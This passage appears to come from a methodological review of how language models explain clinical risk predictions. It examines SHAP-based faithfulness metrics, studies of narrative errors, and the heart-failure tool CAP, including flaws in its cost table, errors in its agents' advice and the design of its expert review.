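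Two other items on agent II's list are not inputs to the model. Agent II counts "first heart failure admission" as a risk factor, but every patient in the dataset was in hospital with a first diagnosis of heart failure, so this can't distinguish one patient from another. It also counts the absence of dialysis as lowering the man's risk. His record has a field called "HD", which the prompt explains as a prescription for loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. HD is also a common abbreviation for haemodialysis, and GPT-4.1 apparently misread it that way.

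### Six ways to get a contributor wrong

The example patient from the first section had three inputs and a predicted risk of about 34%. Suppose her model has three more inputs, whose contributions cancel each other out.

| Input | Value | SHAP value (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 84 | +0.5 |
| Oxygen saturation | 89% | +0.4 |
| Albumin | 38 g/L | −0.3 |
| Obesity | Yes | −0.2 |
| C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) | 40 mg/L | +0.1 |
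| Kidney filtration rate | 48 | +0.1 |

A narrative based on this table can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Error | Example | Why it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong factor | "Her diabetes was a main reason for the score." | Diabetes is not an input |
| Wrong rank | "Low oxygen was the most important factor." | Age contributed more |
| Wrong direction | "Obesity raised her predicted risk." | Obesity lowered it |
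| Wrong value | "Her oxygen saturation is 79%." | It is 89% |
| Invented cause | "Fluid in her lungs has lowered her oxygen." | Neither the table nor the record shows why her oxygen is low |
| Contributor presented as a treatable cause | "Lowering her C-reactive protein would reduce her risk." | A SHAP value describes the model, not the effect of a treatment |

The error in direction is much harder to notice than the error in value, because the sentence about obesity matches what doctors learn about heart disease.

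The wrong rank may affect what a doctor does, even though 0.5 and 0.4 are close, because the doctor can give oxygen but can't change a patient's age. The last error could lead to useless treatment. C-reactive protein rises when something else is wrong, such as an infection, and a drug that lowered it without treating the infection would not help the patient.

### Checking a narrative against the SHAP table

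Researchers can automate part of this check. A second language model reads the narrative and, for each factor it mentions, extracts the rank, the sign (whether the factor raised or lowered the prediction) and the patient's value. A short program then compares these with the SHAP table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) both use this method, which they take from earlier work by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues.

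A tool might write this about the toy patient: "Her risk is above average mainly because her oxygen saturation is 89%. Her age of 84 adds to it, and so does her obesity." The table shows how this text scores on the three extracted items and two other common measures.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Value accuracy | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Sign accuracy | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Rank accuracy | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Jaccard overlap with the top three inputs | 2 shared out of 4 different inputs (0.5) |
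| Share of total SHAP magnitude mentioned | 1.1 of 1.6 (69%) |

One short narrative can therefore score anything from 0% to 100%. The rank accuracy of zero is too harsh, because the narrative swaps two contributors of similar size, which counts as two errors, and leaves out albumin, which moves obesity up one place and counts as a third.

Jaccard overlap ignores rank, sign and value, and it penalises long lists. A narrative that named all six inputs would score 0.5, the same as the text above, because only three of the six are in the top three. The share of SHAP magnitude favours long lists instead, because a narrative that names every input scores 100%, whatever it says about them. Here this measure counts obesity even though the narrative gets the direction wrong.

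Value accuracy depends on how researchers score values that the narrative omits. Van den Bulck and colleagues exclude omitted values from the calculation, while He and Martens count them as correct. If a narrative mentions four factors, gives a value for only one and gets it wrong, its value accuracy is 0% under the first rule and 75% under the second.

A narrative could score perfectly on all five measures and still contain both the invented fluid in the lungs and the advice to lower C-reactive protein. This is a serious gap because these tools are meant partly to explain cause and effect. Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish a narrative from a plain description of SHAP values partly by the causal links it draws.

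The extraction step also introduces errors. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. Vague wording causes some of the errors. If a text calls one factor's effect "slight" and the next one's "minor", readers may disagree about which matters more. In a study by He and Martens, five language models voted on the extraction. All five models had misread four of the 18 narratives that the vote got wrong.

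### When the language model receives the SHAP values

Early systems put SHAP values into prose one at a time, without connecting them. David Martens and colleagues then had a language model turn the values into short stories called SHAPstories. Van den Bulck and colleagues reported that lay users and domain experts both preferred these stories to the raw output and found them easier to understand. Martens also co-wrote that paper and the one with He. Another system, Explingo, used one prompt to write the narrative and a second to grade it.

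Popularity doesn't show that the stories are correct. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether they are, using the records of 400 people whom prediction models had scored unfavourably for credit, promotion, school progress or law school admission. Five language models each wrote an explanation from a person's record and the three largest SHAP values.

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy |
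|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

If GPT-4.1 did as well on hospital data, adding SHAP values to CAP's prompts would make most of the stated directions correct. But at 94.4% accuracy per factor and three factors per narrative, up to one narrative in six would contain a wrong direction. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figure is at most one in 24, and newer models probably do better.

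The errors in direction followed a pattern. In 86% of them, the language model presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such errors "plausible falsehoods", statements that sound reasonable but contradict the SHAP values. For example, one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour every time, but GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it treated longer experience as better.

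Some models also invented reasons for flagging a student when the table listed none. The researchers had set a low threshold for the school data, so for a third of the flagged students, the top three factors all pointed towards passing. Two of the models presented good signs as bad ones, telling students with no failed classes that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

A hospital tool with the same tendencies would do worst on patients whose scores contradict medical expectations. If CAP's prediction model has learned to lower the risk of obese patients, and a language model changed this to "obesity raised the risk", most cardiologists would accept the explanation and miss the odd pattern in the prediction model, which is one of the things an explanation should reveal.

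These errors can also affect some groups more than others. The work-experience mistake affected women more than men, because more women in the data had one to five years of experience. Hiding the person's sex from the language model did not help, since the error depended on the years of experience. In a hospital, a language model that misread one laboratory result would produce more false explanations for groups of patients who more often have that result.

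Of the 100 cases He and Martens used, 20 came from a diabetes dataset and 20 from a stroke dataset. An older DeepSeek model wrote a narrative about the four largest SHAP values for each case. The researchers ran it four times and kept the worst set of narratives, because they wanted errors to correct. In that set, 95.8% of the directions and 99.0% of the values were right, but 31 of the 100 narratives contained at least one error, including 13 of the 40 medical ones. Accuracy per factor can therefore be high even when many explanations contain errors, which matters because the doctor reads the whole explanation.

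In tests by He and Martens, asking for smoother text made a language model's explanations less faithful. The model revised each narrative after other prompts criticised it. Most of these loops reduced errors, but when a prompt also asked for better flow, rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%. Putting related factors next to each other makes the text read well but changes their order.

### When the SHAP values are left out

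In their intensive care study, Zhu and colleagues kept SHAP values out of the prompt and found an average overlap of 0.171 for a single prompt and 0.077 for the four-step pipeline. They generated explanations for 38 patients, but only 14 had SHAP values to compare.

With 14 patients, the 95% intervals for faithfulness are wide and overlap (0.075 to 0.279 for the single prompt and 0.018 to 0.143 for the pipeline), so the data don't firmly show that the pipeline was less faithful. The pipeline's gain in references to guidelines is much clearer, because its interval (0.571 to 0.929) is far above the single prompt's (0.071 to 0.238).

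For comparison with the overlap of 0.171, picking three inputs at random would give an average of about 0.11 from a list of 17 and about 0.06 from a list of 30. The paper doesn't give the number of inputs, but its descriptive table and text mention about 17 measurements that could have been used. If the model used about 17, neither design did clearly better than chance. The language model was giving medically reasonable accounts of the patient that had little connection to the prediction.

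Part of the mismatch may come from missing data rather than errors by the language model. Lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, was one of the five most influential inputs overall, but it was missing for 81.5% of the patients in the data used for the prompts. XGBoost can use the absence of a value in its prediction, but a language model given no lactate result is unlikely to mention lactate.

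The study's "direction consistency" score records whether the text as a whole agreed with the high-risk or low-risk label. It does not measure sign accuracy, because a text could pass while getting every individual factor wrong. The single prompt passed for 13 of 14 patients and the pipeline for 11.

The pipeline probably lost overlap because its steps contained no information about the prediction model. The steps were interpreting the data, applying guidelines, considering possible diagnoses and combining the results, and each one makes the text more like a good clinical note.

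This 0.171 is not directly comparable with the results of Van den Bulck and colleagues, whose language models mentioned 94% to nearly 100% of the top three factors. The language model here had only 3 billion parameters, and the data and measures were different. The models that had SHAP values also had an easier task, because they only had to copy three names from the prompt. None of these studies gave the same language model the same patients with and without SHAP values and then measured faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues did vary the SHAP values in their Taiwanese experiment, but they graded clinical quality rather than faithfulness.

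### NEURON and its judge

*NEURON* describes a system that predicts in-hospital death for intensive care patients with acute heart failure. Its language model (Qwen 2.5, with 14 billion parameters) receives the ranked contributors with their SHAP values and directions, the patient's clinical notes, and published thresholds for each measurement. Ordinary code writes the list of factors and values, which removes many chances for copying errors, and the language model adds the interpretation.

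The narratives covered 94.2% of the SHAP magnitude, but this score only requires them to mention a factor. A stricter measure in the same paper requires the factor's name, value and direction to all be correct, and the narratives scored 71.8% on it. More than a quarter of the required items therefore had something missing or wrong.

The 94.2% coverage figure also excludes some of the prediction model's inputs. Besides 18 ordinary measurements, the model receives 32 numbers that summarise the patient's diagnosis codes. These numbers improve the predictions slightly, but the coverage measure leaves them out because no clinician could interpret them. A complete explanation would include how much they contributed to the score.

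In the paper's main result, the narratives had a "human-aligned" score of 0.807, against 0.558 for plain SHAP text. Each score is the average of four ratings given by another language model, gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters, not by humans. The paper lists a review by clinicians as future work.

| Rating by the language model | Plain SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
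| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |

Nearly all of the narratives' advantage comes from how sensible and useful the text seemed to the judge, and less than 1% comes from faithfulness. The faithfulness rating is also hard to interpret, since the judge gave only 0.753 to text that a program had produced directly from SHAP values. The paper suggests that variation between runs may partly explain this low score. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) may offer another reason, as it cites research in which language-model judges agreed with people about broad qualities but were weaker at checking numbers.

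The 30 runs behind these averages all used the same patient's data and the same retrieved evidence. They show that the system gives similar explanations each time, but not how it performs across different patients.

*NEURON* reports errors that the scores don't capture. Even with strict rules in the prompt, the language model sometimes added information that none of its sources contained. In some runs, a smaller model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, wrote that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two drugs that support a failing heart. The record had a zero for both, and the prompt defined zero to mean that the patient had not received the drug. CAP's dialysis error is similar, because its prompt also described the field correctly.

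### Is SHAP a fair answer key?

All these faithfulness measures treat the SHAP table as correct. He and Martens explicitly assume that the SHAP values are fully faithful to the prediction model.

There are good reasons to check explanations against SHAP values. The values are calculated from the prediction model itself, and they add up to the score that the doctor sees. Without some calculation from the model, a developer could defend any plausible explanation. SHAP also makes errors easy to demonstrate. If a table shows that obesity lowered the prediction by 0.2, a developer can't defend a text that says obesity raised it just by claiming that doctors would agree.

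The main objection to the Jaccard measure is how it handles overlapping inputs. Suppose the toy patient's model used two measures of kidney function and gave each +0.2. Neither would be among the top three inputs, but together they would contribute +0.4, as much as oxygen. A narrative that named weak kidneys as a main reason would describe the model well, but the Jaccard measure would still count that as an error.

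SHAP rankings are also unstable. When *NEURON* slightly changed a patient's inputs and recalculated the top contributors, the new list overlapped the old one by 0.748 on average. A narrative that matched the first list perfectly would therefore lose about a quarter of its score against the second. The order of close contributors is partly noise, so it makes little sense to penalise a tool heavily for getting it wrong.

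These objections are strong against scoring explanations on exact ranks or with a sharp cutoff after the third input. They are weaker when an explanation gives the wrong direction for a large contributor, and they don't apply when it names something that is not an input at all, such as dialysis. Developers could make the answer key fairer by adding up the contributions of related measurements before scoring and treating contributors of nearly equal size as tied. They could also test a disputed claim by changing the input to a typical value and rerunning the prediction model.

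None of this would help with claims about treatment. If the toy patient's C-reactive protein fell from 40 to 5, the prediction model might well give her a lower score, and a tool could report that correctly. But whether she would be less likely to die depends on why it fell. Evidence about that comes from clinical trials and medical knowledge, not from a more accurate SHAP table.

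## Explaining costs and suggesting what to do next

Even a perfect explanation of the 0.10 would not settle where the 86-year-old should be treated. A description of his score can be checked against existing numbers, but a recommendation to keep him in hospital depends on what would happen to him there and at home, which CAP's prediction model doesn't estimate. The model learned how often similar patients died under the care they happened to receive, and a patient's risk of death doesn't show how much he would gain from home care.

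Advice also requires judging how bad it is to keep a dying man on a ward for his last month, compared with sending home a man who needed the hospital. And it depends on facts that are not among CAP's 20 variables, such as whether the patient is already on oxygen, whether anybody could look after him at home, and what he wants.

In CAP, agent II explains costs, agent III suggests ways to reduce uncertainty, and agent IV warns of future risks. Yu and colleagues report in their later abstract that clinicians asked for better technical accuracy on "speculative tasks". The clinician on the team gave agents II and IV average accuracy ratings of 2.1 and 1.7 out of 5. But agent II's worst mistakes for the 86-year-old are errors of arithmetic and reading rather than speculation, and a reader can find them using only the published counts and weights.

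### CAP's cost table

CAP gives home care to patients labelled high risk and standard hospital care to everyone else. Its cost table has a weight for each of the four possible outcomes, on an arbitrary scale rather than in kronor or years of life. A negative cost is a gain. According to the prompt, clinicians chose the weights.

| Cost | True positive (home care, died) | False positive (home care, survived) | True negative (hospital, survived) | False negative (hospital, died) |
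|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life, treatment | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthcare, treatment | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality of life, error | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Healthcare, error | 0 | +0.25 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Total | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0 | +2.0 |

The treatment rows compare home care with hospital care, whether or not the label was right. The error rows add a penalty when the label was wrong. The prompt describes a false positive as someone who goes home and then needs urgent readmission, and a false negative as someone who makes unnecessary hospital visits at the end of life.

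To draw its cost curves, CAP averages each row over the test patients:

E(C; t) = p_TP(t)·C_TP + p_FP(t)·C_FP + p_TN(t)·C_TN + p_FN(t)·C_FN

Here t is the decision threshold, each p is the share of test patients with that outcome at that threshold, and each C is the weight from the table. Raising the threshold moves patients from the two home care groups into the two hospital groups, which changes the average.

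### The published costs for the 86-year-old

Agent II reports the costs at a threshold of 0.10, the same as the man's score. Based on the counts from the first section, 3,844 patients (1,213 true positives and 2,631 false positives) would get home care at −1.0 each. Dividing the total of −3,844 by the 6,005 test patients gives −0.640, the value in the first row of the cost table. The other rows are calculated the same way.

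| Cost | Recalculated | Share, ignoring signs | Agent II's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life, treatment | −0.640 | 49% | −0.294 |
| Healthcare, treatment | −0.320 | 24% | −0.144 |
| Quality of life, error | +0.234 | 18% | +0.108 |
| Healthcare, error | +0.125 | 9% | +0.054 |
| Sum | −0.60 | 100% | −0.276 |

Agent II correctly gives the total as −0.6, but its four components add up to −0.276. The percentages in its text are also correct. The components are wrong because each one is its percentage multiplied by 0.6. For example, 49% of 0.6 is 0.294.

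The percentages are shares of 1.32, the sum of the four amounts when their signs are ignored. For example, if a shop takes in 100 and spends 60, its takings are 62.5% of the 160 that changed hands. Applying that percentage to the profit of 40 gives 25, not the 100 the shop took in. The form that agent II fills in may have made this mistake more likely, because it asks for each cost as a single number with no calculation.

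The doctor never sees the wrong components because CAP's screen shows only the percentages and the total, but the components are included in the prompts for agent IV and the final summary. The mistake in explaining the total is more serious because that explanation appears on the screen.

The cost table shows that all of the gain comes from the 3,844 patients who would be given home care at this threshold. Patients who avoid home care and survive have a cost of zero in every row, so they contribute nothing to the −0.60. The summary at the top wrongly attributes the net benefit to "avoiding unnecessary home care".

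Agent II also attributes the error costs to the wrong type of error. It says they come from continued hospital care and the "missed opportunity for home-based comfort", which are costs of false negatives. But there are only 92 false negatives at this threshold, and 91% of the error costs come from the 2,631 false positives, patients who were sent home and survived.

Both reversals probably have the same cause. The −0.60 is an average for a whole population in a hospital that sends home everyone scoring 0.10 or more, which would include this man. Agent II has his actual label, "low risk", and explains the average as if it resulted from keeping him in hospital. The summary also wrongly places the −0.6 "at the current threshold", which for CAP is 0.24, where the total is considerably closer to zero.

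A doctor is unlikely to catch any of this from the screen, because "Avoiding unnecessary treatment saves money and spares the patient" is a sensible thing to say about a low-risk patient, and the screen does not show the weights that contradict it.

### Weights that favour home care for everyone

If one man's risk is 0.10, the same weights give home care an expected cost of 0.10 × (−1.5) + 0.90 × (−0.75) = −0.825, and hospital care an expected cost of 0.10 × 2.0 + 0.90 × 0 = +0.20. Home care is better by more than a point, yet CAP's final decision is that home care "is not recommended based on current risk and cost-benefit assessment".

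The weights favour home care for every patient at every level of risk. If this patient were certain to survive, the cost would be −0.75 for home care and 0 for hospital care. If he were certain to die, the costs would be −1.5 and +2.0. A hospital that followed these weights would therefore not need a prediction model.

The totals for the test patients show the same thing.

| Threshold | Patients given home care | Average total cost |
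|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone goes home) | 6,005 | −0.91 |
| 0.05 | 4,797 | −0.75 |
| 0.10 | 3,844 | −0.60 |
| 0.20 | 2,537 | −0.35 |
| 0.29 | 1,741 | −0.16 |
| Above every score (nobody goes home) | 0 | +0.43 |

Agent II's output includes part of this pattern. It correctly reports that a threshold of 0.05 has a lower total cost, −0.75, than one of 0.10, although it describes 0.05 as "just above" the man's score. On the screen it calls the possible improvement minimal and recommends hospital care, but doesn't mention where the improvement comes from. Moving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.05 would send another 953 test patients home, of whom 887 survived the year. With CAP's weights, about three-quarters of the gain comes from sending those survivors home.

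*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes this kind of fault and gives two conditions for a reasonable cost table. A false positive must cost more than a true negative, and a false negative must cost more than a true positive. CAP's table meets the second condition, since a false negative costs +2.0 and a true positive costs −1.5. It fails the first, since a false positive costs −0.75 and a true negative costs 0. Elkan points out that when only the first condition fails, labeling everyone positive has the lowest cost.

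The best threshold for any such table follows from setting the expected costs of the two choices equal:

t* = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

For CAP's totals, this gives a threshold of −0.75 / (−0.75 + 3.5) = −0.27. No patient's risk can be below a negative number, so every patient goes home.

The negative threshold probably comes from measuring costs in two different ways. Elkan warns that costs can be measured from any baseline, but the baseline must stay the same throughout. He gives an example from a public dataset of German loan applicants, whose cost table assigned the bank a cost of 1 for refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 for refusing one who would have defaulted. The two costs should be equal, because a bank that refuses a loan is left with the same money either way. The table counted the missed profit as a loss in the first case but did not count the avoided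 loss as a gain in the second.

CAP measures treatment costs relative to standard hospital care and error costs relative to the correct label. Sending a dying patient home therefore subtracts 1.5 from the cost for avoiding hospital, while keeping a dying patient in hospital adds 2.0, largely for not being at home. This appears to count the same difference twice. Some of the 2.0 could be a separate harm, such as aggressive treatment near death, but the prompt describes it only as unnecessary hospital visits and higher costs.

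Without the treatment rows, a false positive costs 0.75, a false negative costs 2.0, and correct labels cost nothing. The best threshold is then 0.75 / 2.75 = 0.27, close to the 0.24 that CAP uses, and hospital care becomes the better choice for the 86-year-old, at a cost of 0.20 against 0.675 for home care. The recommendation may therefore be sound, since the clinicians' error weights support it. But the supposed savings that CAP cites for it come from the treatment rows, which support the opposite recommendation.

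The team presents the weights in the cost table as an example that other users can adapt, not as a policy for real patients. It chose the threshold by F1 score rather than cost, so the weights did not decide anyone's label. But the tool's explanation to the doctor wrongly presents the cost-benefit assessment as supporting its decision, when the assessment as published supports the opposite one. None of the prompts includes an instruction for GPT-4.1 to check whether the costs and the label agree.

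A doctor who thinks that sending a survivor home by mistake is more harmful than the table assumes could reach a different answer without holding an extreme view. If the two false positive penalties added up to 1.9 instead of 0.75, and nothing else changed, home and hospital care would have about the same expected cost for the 86-year-old. With a larger total, hospital care would have the lower expected cost.

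Reasonable clinicians give very different weights to unnecessary treatment and missed disease. Van Calster and colleagues report that doctors from several countries discussed how high the probability of ovarian cancer should be before they recommended advanced surgery, and their thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer treated, compared with 1.5 at a 40% threshold. The weights can also depend on the patient's preferences and the health system. A language model given one fixed set of weights can't reflect these differences unless its prompt says how the answer changes with the weights.

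Van Calster and colleagues recommend decision curve analysis, a different way of weighing errors, as an essential part of testing a model. It compares the model with treating everyone and treating nobody. It derives the penalty for a false positive from the threshold itself, and this penalty is never negative, so unnecessary treatment can't count as a benefit. The CAP team drew these curves for all its models but didn't include them in the prompts. It preferred its own curves for the agents because they separate the patient's quality of life from the costs to the health service. That separation is useful to a doctor, provided that the weights behind the curves make sense.

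### Suggested tests and precautions

Agents III and IV have less arithmetic to get wrong, but their prompts contain much less information to support what they write. Agent III is prompted to suggest "action points" that would let clinicians make a more confident prediction for the patient, and Agent IV to suggest ways to reduce the risks of treatment.

Their suggestions for the 86-year-old, and the summary's version of them, range from specific to unsupported. A suggestion is unsupported if neither his record nor the figures in the prompts give a reason for it, though it may still be good medicine.

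| Suggestion | Relevant information | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat pulse oximetry, measure arterial blood gases, assess the need for oxygen | Oxygen saturation of 85% | Follows from the data |
| Frailty scale and handgrip strength | Aged 86, walks with an aid | Follows from the data |
| Daily weight, fluid balance, repeat NT-proBNP | Heart failure | Generic |
| Fall prevention, discharge planning, early follow-up | Age and diagnosis | Generic |
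| Careful diuretic titration (adjusting the dose step by step) | No loop diuretic prescribed in the past year | Unsupported |
| Closer monitoring "will further reduce" missed complications | None | Unsupported |

The advice about oxygen is the best of these because it addresses the most worrying value in the record and a doctor could act on it at once. Agent III also correctly notes that the model may give that value too little weight. But in a real hospital, nurses would have responded to a saturation of 85% long before anyone opened a risk tool, so the advice may add little.

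The generic suggestions apply to almost any 86-year-old in hospital with heart failure. Their only harm is that they take time to read and may hide the one item that needs attention. The prompts include instructions to avoid "stating obvious facts" and to be specific to the patient, but GPT-4.1 followed them only partly. It attached the man's age or kidney function to standard advice, which makes the advice look more personal than it is.

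In its diuretic advice, agent IV assumed that the man was taking one of these drugs. He may well be, since doctors often give them to people in hospital with heart failure, and a kidney filtration rate of 52 would be a good reason to choose the dose carefully. But the record shows only that nobody prescribed him a loop diuretic in the previous year, not whether he has since started one or at what dose. Agent IV could have asked whether he was taking one. The prescription history is in the "HD" field, which agent II misread as dialysis. Agent IV received agent II's reply and may have made the same mistake.

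Agent II's reply contains another contradiction that a doctor would notice. It lists "marked hypoxemia" (low blood oxygen) and "markedly elevated" blood pressure as risk factors, then gives "stable vital signs" as a reason for reassurance. Oxygen saturation and blood pressure are both vital signs, and CAP's table of patient characteristics lists them as such. The record contains only one value for each, so it can't show that they stayed constant either.

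### Advice that answers a different question

Agent III's tests would help a doctor understand this man, but most of them can't make CAP's prediction more certain. Blood gases, grip strength and a frailty scale are not among the model's 20 inputs, so their results would leave his score at 0.10. A new oxygen saturation or NT-proBNP result could change it.

The man's body mass index is a placeholder in the model's input, and anyone with a scale and a tape measure could replace it with a real value. Agent III suggests tracking his daily weight to detect fluid, but not calculating his body mass index. Doing so might have only a small effect on his score, but it is the most direct answer to the question at the top of agent III's panel, "How can prediction uncertainty be reduced?" GPT-4.1 couldn't identify the placeholder because its prompt doesn't mark filled-in values.

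Agent IV's prompt instructs GPT-4.1 to assume that treatment has begun and to warn about the risks of the treatment, not to reduce mortality. But the panel's heading is "How can future risks be mitigated?", which a doctor would naturally take to mean the man's risk of dying. Agent II's prompt defines "treatment" as the home care programme, but agent IV's prompt does not repeat the definition. GPT-4.1 apparently took the word in its ordinary sense and wrote about mobility, diuretics and other drugs "throughout the hospital stay".

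The timing of the advice is also doubtful. One of the 20 inputs is the length of the hospital stay, 5.1 days for this man, which in the training data was final only at discharge. If doctors run CAP at discharge, as this input implies, advice for the rest of the stay comes too late. If they run it earlier, the model receives the length of a partial stay, although it was trained on complete ones.

Following the prompt literally would also have been odd, because agent IV would have been warning about home care when CAP had just ruled it out for this man. But those warnings could have been useful to a doctor who disagreed with the label. If he went home, somebody would have to check his oxygen, perhaps supply it, and know when to send him back to hospital. Agent IV's on-screen text doesn't mention oxygen.

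## The expert review of the heart failure tool

Three clinicians judged whether doctors would find CAP's text helpful and its advice realistic. Recalculating the published figures can reveal arithmetic errors, but it can't answer those questions. The clinicians all reviewed the same ten invented patients, each with a risk score, cost curves and text from the four agents.

One of the three, Helen Sjöland, co-wrote the CAP paper. For each patient, she gave every agent two scores from 1 to 5 and recorded faults on a checklist. Yu and colleagues call this the development review. In a separate user review, two specialists who had not helped to build the tool, one in emergency medicine and one in cardiology, worked through the ten cases with it and answered twelve questions after each.

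Sjöland helped design the methods and secure the funding, so she had some reason to hope for good results. The low scores she gave are therefore more convincing than the high ones.

### The ten invented patients

The patients are five men and five women aged 65 to 86. Their average predicted risk is about 19%, close to the 22% of real patients who died within the year.

In other ways the ten profiles are not typical of the real patients. Eight have an oxygen saturation below 94%, compared with at most about a quarter of the real patients. Seven have a haemoglobin above 138 g/L, compared with about a quarter of the real patients. One of these seven is a 65-year-old woman with cancer and a haemoglobin of 170 g/L, although the upper limit of normal for women is 153. Clinicians on the project reviewed every profile, but a group of profiles can be unusual even when each value looks possible.

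The low oxygen values may have made the agents look better than they would on a real ward. Agent III's best suggestion for the 86-year-old was to recheck his oxygen, which would have suited most of the other nine patients too. For a patient with a saturation of 96%, the agent might have offered only generic suggestions.

Only two of the ten invented patients, with scores of 0.251 and 0.62, are above the decision threshold, compared with roughly a third of the real test patients. The reviewers therefore saw at most two cases in which a patient could be wrongly labeled "high risk", the error that could deprive a patient of hospital treatment. They also could not check whether a label was wrong, because invented patients have no outcomes.

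### The developer-clinician's scores

The table gives Sjöland's average scores over the ten patients, with her main complaints as Yu and colleagues summarise them.

| Agent | Question | Reliability | Accuracy | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | How certain is the risk prediction? | 4.70 | 4.20 | Some inappropriate terms and unsupported advice |
| II | How do I interpret the CIP cost curves? | 4.00 | 2.10 | Speculation about quality of life and healthcare costs |
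| III | How can prediction uncertainty be reduced? | 3.60 | 2.30 | Sometimes overconfident, partly unsubstantiated |
| IV | How can future risks be mitigated? | 2.60 | 1.70 | Unrealistic and frequently ungrounded |

It isn't clear what the "reliability" column measures. The score is "reliability" in the paper's results section, "relevance" in the methods section and "Usefulness" in the column heading on Sjöland's form. Usefulness fits the numbers better than reliability does. Agent II's text scored 4.00 in this column but only 2.10 for accuracy. It would be strange to call an inaccurate text reliable, but a doctor could easily find it useful to have the cost curves explained and still object to much of the explanation.

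"Accuracy" has a similar problem. The main text describes it as clinical accuracy and the supplement as factual accuracy. A sentence can match the patient's record and still be clinically wrong, so a score of 2 could reflect either a factual or a clinical error. The score probably doesn't cover faithfulness, because nothing in the paper suggests that Sjöland compared the text with each patient's SHAP values.

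If she used whole numbers, agent IV's average means that its ten accuracy scores add up to 17, so at least three of them must have been 1, the lowest possible. Agent II's add up to 21, which could mean nine scores of 2 and one of 3. A few bad cases can't explain agent IV's low average, because even its better replies must have scored poorly.

### From description to advice

Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents are best at describing and explaining, and that "speculative or forward-looking guidance" needs more work. The difference is probably due to the prompts. Agent I has to describe the counts of correct and incorrect predictions it is given, while Agent IV has to warn about the risks of a treatment without any information about what the treatment involves or how patients fare on it.

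The scores only partly support this conclusion. Usefulness, if that is what the first column measures, falls steadily from agent I to agent IV. Accuracy drops by 2.1 points from agent I to agent II, but the last three agents are within 0.6 points of each other. Agent II is supposed to explain cost curves, which is a descriptive task, yet it scored slightly lower for accuracy than agent III, which gives advice.

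Some of the difference may arise because clinicians notice some errors more easily than others. An experienced doctor will see at once that a recommendation is unrealistic, but will find it much harder to see that a false negative rate of 7.1% has the wrong denominator, as in agent I's reply about the 86-year-old. Sjöland's form is organised by the panels on CAP's screen, so she probably scored the short version of each reply, and agent I's short version leaves out the fractions. Her score of 4.20 for agent I may mean that its text contained few errors a doctor would notice.

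A statistician who had the counts might have ranked the agents differently. Agent IV would probably still have done badly, but agent I might have lost much of its lead.

### Eleven kinds of fault

Sjöland's checklist has eleven categories. Yu and colleagues name the five that came up most often.

| Category | Among the five most common |
|---|---|
| Superfluous or obvious | |
| Unasked for | Yes |
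| Repetitive | |
| Wrong terms or expressions | |
| Incorrect or overreaching medical terminology | Yes |
| Hallucination (unfounded advice) | |
| Overbearing advice about minor details | Yes |
| Overly confident commands ("shall", "must") | Yes |
| Unrealistic or idealistic advice | Yes |
| Advice to distrust or overrule the prediction model | |
| Unclear meaning for the clinician | |

The paper doesn't publish the flagged phrases, but the text about the 86-year-old patient contains likely candidates. The summary on his screen includes the instruction that treatment planning "must prioritize" adjusting his diuretics to his kidney function, though his record shows no diuretic. Agent III's text refers to "evolving multi-organ dysfunction" in a man whose record shows moderately weak kidneys and low oxygen, which seems a good example of overreaching terminology. Agent II ends its explanation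 of the cost curves by recommending continued hospital-based care, although the question above its panel is only about how to read the curves.

The prompts may have encouraged the commanding tone. They describe GPT-4.1 as "a highly precise medical AI assistant" and list "subjective or vague recommendations" among the things to avoid. A cautious phrase such as "consider whether he needs a diuretic" could count as vague under that rule in a way that "must" could not. Changing the instruction might remove many of the commands, but the politer suggestions that replaced them could be just as unfounded.

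Hallucination is not among the five most common faults, which is surprising because Sjöland described agent IV's guidance as frequently ungrounded. The categories overlap, so she may have classified some ungrounded suggestions as "unrealistic" or "unasked for". Yu and colleagues publish no counts, so readers can't tell how often each fault occurred or in which agents.

The checklist also has no category for a wrong number, a misread field or a factor with the wrong direction, and its "hallucination" category covers only advice. Neither Agent II's confusion of diuretics with dialysis nor its claim that the savings came from avoiding home care would fit any of the eleven categories well. Reviewers could have noted such errors in the comments, but people using a checklist tend to look for the faults it lists, and these are mostly about advice and wording.

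### The questions for the outside specialists

The two outside specialists rated twelve statements after each case, also from 1 to 5, and could add comments under five headings. The table paraphrases the statements and groups them by topic.

| Topic | Statements |
|---|---|
| Confidence | The risk score made the clinician more confident (1); the score and the tool together did so (2) |
| Reliance | The clinician relied on the model and tool instead of clinical judgement (3) |
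| Costs | The curves made the trade-offs clearer (4) |
| Uncertainty | The tool suggested practical steps to reduce it (5); the tool gave false reassurance about it (6) |
| Future risk | The guidance was informative (7) |
| Patient and population | Combining the two kinds of information was helpful (8) |
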